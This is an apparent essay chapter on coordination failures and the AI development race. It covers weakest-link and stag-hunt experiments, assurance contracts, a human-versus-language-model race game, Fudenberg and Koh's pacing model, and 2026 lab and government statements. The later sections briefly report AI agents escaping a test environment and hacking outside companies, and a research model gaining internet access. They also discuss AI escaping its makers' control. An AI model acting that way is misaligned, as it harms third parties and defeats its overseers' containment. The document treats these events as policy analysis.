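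### Growing a group slowly

Large firms and communities do manage to coordinate, and Weber suspected that this is partly because they start small. To test this, Weber had groups of 12 students play almost the same game, with every payoff 40 cents lower. In five control groups, all 12 students played from the start, and the lowest choice fell to 1 in every group. The other groups started with only two students. After several rounds, the rest began joining, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew.

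In nine of the growing groups, newcomers knew the lowest choice in every earlier round. Three of these groups were still at 7 when they reached 12 members, and stayed there for at least two rounds. Two more stayed at 5 and 3 for a while, and the other four fell to 1. In three further groups, newcomers waited in another room and learned nothing about the earlier rounds. All three groups were at 1 by the time they had eight members. Slow growth helped only when newcomers knew what the group had achieved and the existing members were aware of this.

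The sample is small, with twelve growing groups and five controls. If each group counts as one observation, the advantage of the nine informed groups over the controls has a one-sided p-value of about 0.1, so chance could explain it. However, no group of 12 that started at full size reached 7 in any round.

In a companion experiment, Weber let four students decide how fast to add members to their groups. All four went too fast, and the groups' lowest choices dropped. Two started again more slowly and built groups of 12 that settled at 6 and 7.

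### Raising the reward

Weber's method is useful to someone founding an organisation, but not to a large group that is already stuck. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2004) first trapped groups in a bad equilibrium and then tried to get them out. Four students played the employees of a firm, and each chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours a week. Each employee lost 5 points for every hour of their own effort and received a bonus for every hour put in by whoever worked least.

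The bonus began at 6 points an hour. At that rate, an employee who moved from 0 to 10 hours gave up 50 points and got back 60 if all three colleagues did the same. The move made sense only for someone who was at least about 94 per cent sure that each colleague would also make it. After ten rounds, the lowest effort was zero in 45 of the 58 groups.

The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 in most of the groups. Of the 38 groups that were at zero when they got a raise, 15 had everyone working 40 hours ten rounds later, and 11 were still at zero. Groups whose bonus stayed at 6 showed no improvement on average. Bigger raises worked no better, even though a bonus of 14 cuts the confidence you need in each colleague to about 71 per cent. Only 7 of the 24 groups that received it reached full effort, against 8 of the 14 that received a smaller raise. The published version of the study,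 Brandts and Cooper (2006), also reports that large increases had no more effect than small ones.

Brandts and Cooper think the raise worked mainly as a signal that everybody saw at the same moment, which gave players an occasion to raise their effort together. In ten groups, the experimenters later cut the bonus from 14 back to 6. Eight of these groups had climbed above zero effort by then, and four of the eight kept their gains. A temporary reward can have a lasting effect in this game because full effort is an equilibrium even at the lower bonus. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, players would have a reason to defect again as soon as the reward stopped.

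The employees could also see how hard each colleague had worked. In related experiments, Brandts and Cooper found that groups who saw only the lowest effort among their members were less likely to recover after a raise.

### Pledges that bind only if others join

An assurance contract needs only an organiser whom people trust, while raising a bonus takes a manager with money to spend. Suppose ten neighbours could share a well that costs $1,000 and is worth $150 to each of them. Each is asked to pledge $100, and the organiser collects the money only if all ten pledge. A neighbour who pledges gains $50 if the other nine do too, and loses nothing if they don't.

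Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, but it isn't always better. If everyone expects several others to refuse, nobody gains by signing, so general refusal is still a Nash equilibrium. Even a small effort can then keep people from signing. If signing takes $2 worth of time, it is worth doing only for someone who thinks the chance of success is above 4 per cent.

In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract, which pays people who pledge to a project if the project then fails. Suppose the organiser promises $5 to everyone who signed if fewer than ten do. Signing now beats refusing by $50 if the other nine sign and by $5 if they don't, and either amount more than covers the $2 of time. All ten should therefore sign, in which case the organiser pays no bonuses. The organiser still takes a risk, because if one neighbour turns out not to want a well, the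 organiser owes the other nine a total of $45.

The argument is weaker if the project doesn't need everyone. If the well cost $800 and eight pledges were enough, a neighbour who expected eight others to sign could refuse and use the well for free. Robyn Dawes and colleagues tested this kind of situation in 1986 with groups of seven, where everyone won a bonus if enough members contributed. A money-back guarantee did little to raise contributions, but requiring everyone to pay once enough people had volunteered raised them much more. The temptation to let others pay seems to have held people back more than the fear of wasting their money.

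Tabarrok's bonus has done better in the laboratory. In 2021 Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas reported that such bonuses could raise the success rate of fundraising campaigns by half or more. Offering them only to early contributors worked about as well and cost less.

Yudkowsky points out in his book that people must trust a pledge and also know that others trust it. Laboratory subjects have little reason to doubt that the experimenter will refund their money. But a scientist who pledges to leave a journal if enough colleagues do must believe that those colleagues will leave, and that they believe the same of everyone else. A bonus paid if the pledge fails makes others' beliefs matter less, but it doesn't help an organiser nobody trusts, because anyone who doubts the refund will also doubt the bonus.

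### An AI race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online to play rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points in the round itself. Two safe players got 1 point each, and two unsafe players got 2 each. If the players chose differently, the unsafe one got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

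The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the pair.

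If both players are always safe, each expects 59 points, which is half the prize plus 1 point for each of nine rounds. If both are always unsafe, each expects 68 points times the chance of avoiding a setback. If one is always safe and the other always unsafe, the safe player loses the race and expects 5.4 points, while the unsafe player expects 121.6 points times the chance of avoiding a setback.

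| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 109.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 48.6 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 12.2 |

At 10 per cent, unsafe development is better whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players do better than two safe ones, so the equilibrium is not a bad one for them. At 60 and 90 per cent, the game is a stag hunt in which each player does best by matching the rival and both prefer mutual safety. Against a safe rival, safe development yields 59, while unsafe development yields 48.6 at 60 per cent and 12.2 at 90 per cent. Against an unsafe rival, unsafe development yields 27.2 and 6.8 respectively, while safe development yields 5.4. Between about 13 and 51 per cent, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, but the experimenters tested no value in that range.

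The two stag hunts differ greatly in how much trust they require. When the maximum risk is 60 per cent, a player needs to be 68 per cent sure that the rival will develop safely before choosing to do the same. When the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the player needs to be only 3 per cent sure. Against a rival equally likely to develop safely or unsafely, safe development has an average payoff of 32.2 in both games, while unsafe development has an average payoff of 37.9 in the first and 9.5 in the second. Unsafe development is therefore risk-dominant in the first game, and safe development is risk-dominant in the second.

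People's choices did not reflect this difference. The 338 participants in the main regressions, which leave out the first round, chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent risk. In a plan registered before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at the higher risk, and that their choices among a set of gambles would be related to how often they chose unsafe development. The data supported neither prediction. In the 10 per cent condition, which the experimenters added later, the unsafe share was 64 per cent, a modest but statistically significant difference.

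Because participants could switch between safe and unsafe development during the race, two players who always play safe are no longer in equilibrium. Suppose your rival always plays safe and the race lasts nine rounds. If you choose unsafe development once and safe development eight times, you win by half a step and take the whole prize. Your risk of a setback is under 7 per cent when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, so you can expect about 103 points instead of 59.

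Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added two strategies that copy the rival's last move. One starts with a safe move and the other with an unsafe one. With all four strategies, every equilibrium at 60 per cent consists of unsafe play, and the only equilibrium at 90 per cent is for both players to start safe and then copy each other. This analysis also predicts a large difference between the two conditions, but no such difference appeared.

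### Rivals' moves and falling behind

Neither prediction was supported, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. When a player had just chosen safety and was about level in the race, the odds of choosing unsafe development next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. This may overstate the rival's influence, because both players were also reacting to earlier events in the race. A second regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, gives a ratio of about 1.3, just short of statistical significance.

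The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safety, the one behind was more likely to choose unsafe development next, but this result is statistically significant only when the regression controls for each player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, those who were behind were slightly less likely to choose it again. These patterns need testing on new participants because the researchers found them after their original predictions had failed.

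### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, published *Humans Are More Diverse*, which compared seven language models with the human players over the first five rounds of the same game. The humans chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano was close at 54 per cent. GPT-5-nano (17 per cent), Claude Sonnet 5 (22 per cent) and Claude Opus 5 (33 per cent) chose it less often, while three Gemini models chose it more often, at 73 to 83 per cent.

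Human players and models differed more than the averages show. People varied a great deal at every level of risk, while each model tended to repeat a few patterns. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its choices changed much more with the payoffs than people's did.

When Pham and colleagues changed the prompt's description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking, the unsafe share rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's unsafe share in this game is therefore a poor guide to any fixed attitude to risk it may have.

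It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which correctly recalled the rules 97 per cent of the time but correctly worked out expected payoffs only 17 per cent of the time. The larger models may do much better, but a valid move doesn't show that a player has followed the race.

### From small games to large stakes

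The sums in all these experiments were small. Van Huyck's students could earn at most about $35 in a typical two-hour session, and players in the AI race could earn up to £5 on top of a fixed £2 fee. But larger stakes would not necessarily free a stuck group. Multiplying every payoff in a stag hunt by a thousand doesn't change how confident a player must be that others will cooperate, if the player cares only about the average result. People who dislike large losses would need even more confidence, as with van Damme and Carlsson's $90,000 bet.

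Laboratory games make it easier to isolate causes. Weber changed what newcomers knew while keeping the payoffs the same, which nobody could do with a real industry. The weakest-link experiments also show that people can end up in the worst equilibrium even when the payoffs are printed in front of them and everyone would gain from a better one.

The percentages don't carry over to companies or governments. We can't infer from a rate of 56 per cent in a game between anonymous strangers how many AI developers will cut corners. Developers can talk to each other and sign contracts, and they answer to regulators. They also disagree about how large the risks are, whereas the experimenters told every player the exact odds. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, while a serious AI accident could also harm the developer's rivals and people outside the race.

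## Is the AI race an inferior equilibrium?

The people who run AI companies often say they can't slow down because a rival would overtake them. Whether that makes the race an inferior equilibrium depends on what each company would do if it knew that all the others would slow down. It would slow down too if the race is a stag hunt, but would keep going and take the lead if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. A company might even like its chances so much that it would refuse a slowdown that bound everyone.

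Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual reading of the race as a prisoner's dilemma. A joint slowdown might reduce the danger, but a company or country that slowed down alone could lose the race. This description fits a stag hunt just as well, since a lone stag hunter also goes home with nothing. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the United States and China face a "trust dilemma", which is another name for a stag hunt. They reason that an AI powerful enough to be worth racing for would also be powerful enough to escape its makers' control or provoke a war. Each government should therefore prefer that nobody builds it, and would race only for fear that the other will. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen disagrees with both readings. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he dismissed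 the fear of extinction and urged the United States to develop AI as fast as it could to beat China.

### Two firms and a moving threshold

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2013. In the model, each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. The danger grows with the number of teams and with their hostility to each other. It also grows when teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that sees a close rival gives up more safety.

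Nobody in that model can respond to what a rival does. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. Safety research moves a threshold forward at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. No disaster can occur while neither firm is above the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can strike at any time, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters strike) never falls as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, even if only one of them had passed the threshold.

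Until then, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at a rate of *e* to the power α*A* − β*B*. A firm's progress raises its own profit and lowers its rival's, but because α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together. The firms discount future profits at a rate *r*. They can pace, with both advancing at speed *g* along the threshold and running no risk, or race, with both going at full speed forever. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth the same as it is under the actual hazard.

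In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1, *r* is 3, *g* is 1/2 and the effective hazard is 0.9, and the firms start level at the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5, so each firm gets a value of 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.40, per unit of its starting profit rate. If both race, profits grow at a rate of 1, but the hazard acts like extra discounting, so each firm gets 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or about 0.345. Both firms are therefore better off if both pace than if both race.

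They may still race. Only the leader can reduce the risk by slowing down, because the more capable firm determines it. A leader that drops from full speed to the safe speed while its rival races escapes a hazard of 0.9 but gives up profit growth of α(1 − *g*), which is 1 here, so it does better to keep racing. When both firms race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow faster by only (α − β)(1 − *g*), or 0.5, because each firm's progress reduces the other's profit. The values 0.5 and 1 are the cutoffs between the model's three regions.

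| Effective hazard in the example | What is an equilibrium | What both firms prefer from a tie at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | Racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing | Pacing (at exactly 0.5 they are indifferent) |
| Above 1 | Pacing only | Pacing |

In the middle region, racing is an inferior equilibrium in the strict sense. Pacing is stable there because if one firm sped up, its rival would too, and the first firm would get 0.345 from racing instead of 0.40 from pacing.

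Below 0.5, each firm does better in the race than it would in a joint slowdown, so the firms are not trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. The people who lose are not players in the game, because the firms care about a disaster only for the profits they would lose. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about the wider harm would be more willing to slow down.

They also give an example of a leader that starts at the threshold with its rival 0.1 units of capability behind. If the rival will always race, racing at once is worth 0.3448 to the leader, and slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.3396. By the same formulas, slowing down is worth about 0.370 to the leader if the rival will also slow down after catching up. A leader choosing between these plans should therefore slow down if it sees more than about a 17 per cent chance that the rival will do the same.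 The leader needs far less trust than the hunters did, because it can go back to racing if it turns out to be wrong.

### Secret progress and late starts

The low figure depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a model and deploying it. During the lag, a firm can race without its rival noticing. By the time the rival responds, the first firm has a lead that it will keep.

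If the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, their formula implies that joint pacing remains an equilibrium only up to a lag of about 0.61 units of time. By then, a secret racer's capability gains have raised its profit rate about 84 per cent above what it would have been under pacing. With a lag of 1, racing in secret is worth 0.41 and pacing is worth 0.40. Both firms still prefer joint pacing to a joint race, but joint pacing is no longer an equilibrium, so secrecy has turned their stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. An outside evaluator who can see unreleased models would restore the stag hunt. Information therefore helps in this newer model, the opposite of what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found, because firms can use what they learn to respond to a rival's move.

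Pacing can also come too late. A pause does not make existing models safe, so firms already above the threshold keep running the risk until safety research catches up, and they give up growth while they wait. With the same constant hazard, two tied firms will pause only if they are within about 0.06 units of the threshold. Racing firms cover that distance in 0.12 units of time, and after that neither has a reason to stop. When safety research is far behind, a leader races forever even in the strategies Fudenberg and Koh designed to support pacing. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but if risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close the speed of safety research comes to the firms' top speed.

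None of these numbers is an estimate for real companies. The model has two firms with identical prospects, and nobody new can enter. It has no finish line or prize for winning, unlike Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, whereas real companies can move staff into or out of it and may need advanced models to study their dangers. Perhaps most importantly, both firms know the hazard. If one of them believed it was 0.3, it would value a joint race at 1/2.3, or 0.43, and would turn down a joint slowdown worth 0.40 however much it trusted its rival.

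### What AI companies say they would do

Some AI leaders have come close to saying that they would slow down if others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said at the forum that if China could not get advanced chips, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and that he was confident the two of them could work it out.

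Such statements are weak evidence of what companies want, for the same reason Aumann gave for doubting the hunter's promise. Every company gains when its rivals slow down, whether or not it plans to slow down itself, so every company has a reason to speak in favour of pacing.

Companies have also weakened their promises to hold back even if their rivals don't. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 2023 pledge to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping alone would help nobody. A company would do this in a prisoner's dilemma, but also in a stag hunt if it expected the others to race, so these changes don't show which game the companies are in.

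By the summer, public statements from inside the companies had changed. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, which Axios reports no leading lab had explicitly done before. In July, employees of several leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which nearly 1,400 had signed by September. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. Most of the signatories don't set their employers' pace. Sam Altman, who does set OpenAI's, said that the company had helped shape the letter's wording and that pacing was in everyone's interest.

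Earlier in the year, Amodei had argued that even a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. He changed his position on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the swarm of OpenAI agents that had attacked outside companies in July could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others.

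*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals backed him within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. In a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. He had already hinted at a joint safety plan in an interview with Oreskovic (2026), *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*. In their replies, none of the three named a speed or said which other companies would have to agree first.

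The promise about evaluators matters more than the general support, because a company that planned to race in secret would not want outsiders watching it train its models. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, letting outsiders watch is the step that makes pacing easier to sustain. But evaluators can only report that a company is racing, so somebody else has to respond.

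The companies may also disagree about who should give way. In the model's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is ahead eventually slows down and lets the other catch up, if the gap and the risk allow. But Amodei wants pacing to preserve companies' commercial advantage and the US lead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for it to slow down. A rule that kept every company in its current place would suit Anthropic better than its rivals. Like the friends choosing a pub, the companies could all prefer some agreement to none and still fail to settle on one.

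### What companies have done

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that protect them from competitors. The test is unfair because a company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown could still refuse to go first. But Sacks is right that we would learn more if a company made a sacrifice than if it issued another statement.

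OpenAI has paused some of its work without waiting for its rivals to do the same, so it evidently does not think pausing alone always means losing the race. It paused training after its agents escaped from a test environment in July and hacked at least two other companies. In August, it announced a two-week pause in some training. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader facing a high enough hazard will also slow down briefly against a rival that always races. But OpenAI's pauses were short and followed its own containment failures. A company that cared only about winning might also have paused, to avoid lawsuits or a worse accident.

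The evidence from fundraising is also mixed. Altman delayed OpenAI's public share offering, saying the company had too much safety work to do. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and included a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who pay such prices expect growth, which makes a later slowdown more expensive.

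In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would bind Anthropic and its rivals. It would include risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit, perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and believes careful developers can make the risks very small. We would expect a request for such a law both from a company that wants to escape a prisoner's dilemma and from a leader that wants protection, so Sacks's charge is hard to settle without knowing whom the final rules would hold back.

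### Washington and Beijing

Governments could change the payoffs, but the US government has so far preferred to speed AI up. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. As Basu describes it, the companies press ahead and police themselves. Sacks treated the accord as the companies accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only a start. A company could sign it regardless of which game it thought it was playing.

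American companies also face a legal obstacle, because competitors that agree to limit their output may break antitrust law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wants a waiver so that AI companies can coordinate. Demski's claim that most supposed prisoner's dilemmas are really bargaining problems was weakest for rival advertisers, who cannot legally collude. Without a waiver, AI companies are partly in the same position.

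Even Amodei wrote in September that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because otherwise those projects would pull ahead. A stag hunter behaves the same way when he expects his partner to chase a hare. But this would also be the right policy if China preferred to race whatever America did, and we cannot tell from American companies' statements whether it does.

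Berkowitz saw no comparable call for restraint in China in September. The Chinese government had proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, though mainly to share the technology and agree on standards. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would give each side a little more information about the other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher form of restraint, in which each country holds back because the other could sabotage its data centres. The threat of sabotage would change the payoffs without requiring trust, but a mistaken attack could start the conflict the threat is meant to prevent.

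### Yudkowsky on the race

Yudkowsky puts much of the blame for the AI race on mistaken beliefs rather than on an inferior equilibrium. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everybody, including its makers, so nobody can win the race. Yudkowsky had written in *Time* in 2023 that anyone who talks of an arms race is a fool, because humanity will live or die together.

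A simple example shows how much depends on this belief. Suppose two governments each value survival at 100 and expect a benefit of 1 from building superintelligence before it kills everyone. Building is then worth 1 whatever the other does, while holding back is worth 100 if the other also holds back and 0 if it builds. This is a stag hunt, and each does better by holding back if it is more than 1 per cent confident that the other will too. Now suppose they put the risk of disaster at 10 per cent and value winning the race at 150. Building alone is then worth 135, so each does better by building even if it is certain the other will hold back.

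If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, persuading governments of it would solve most of the trust problem. But many researchers think the danger is much smaller, and Amodei wants to slow down rather than stop partly because he believes careful work can make the risks very small. Because people disagree this much about the danger, they are not just waiting for each other to act.

Coordination still matters in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares think that many officials and researchers are more worried than they admit, because none of them wants to be the only one who sounds alarmist. If each would speak up once enough others had, their silence is an inferior equilibrium, much like the investors' refusal to fund blond founders. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that no company or country can make the world safe by stopping alone.

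Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a treaty that stops the race everywhere. Countries would gather the most powerful chips where inspectors can monitor them, and they suggest that nobody should have more than eight of the best chips of 2024 outside such supervision. Governments would also ban research into more powerful AI methods and, as a last resort, use force against a data centre that broke the rules. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a similar draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead. This draft goes much further than Amodei's proposals, which would let development continue more slowly.

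Yudkowsky and Soares offer ordinary readers an assurance contract, a pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 people make the same pledge. Politicians who saw a crowd that large would have less reason to fear that they were the only ones worried.
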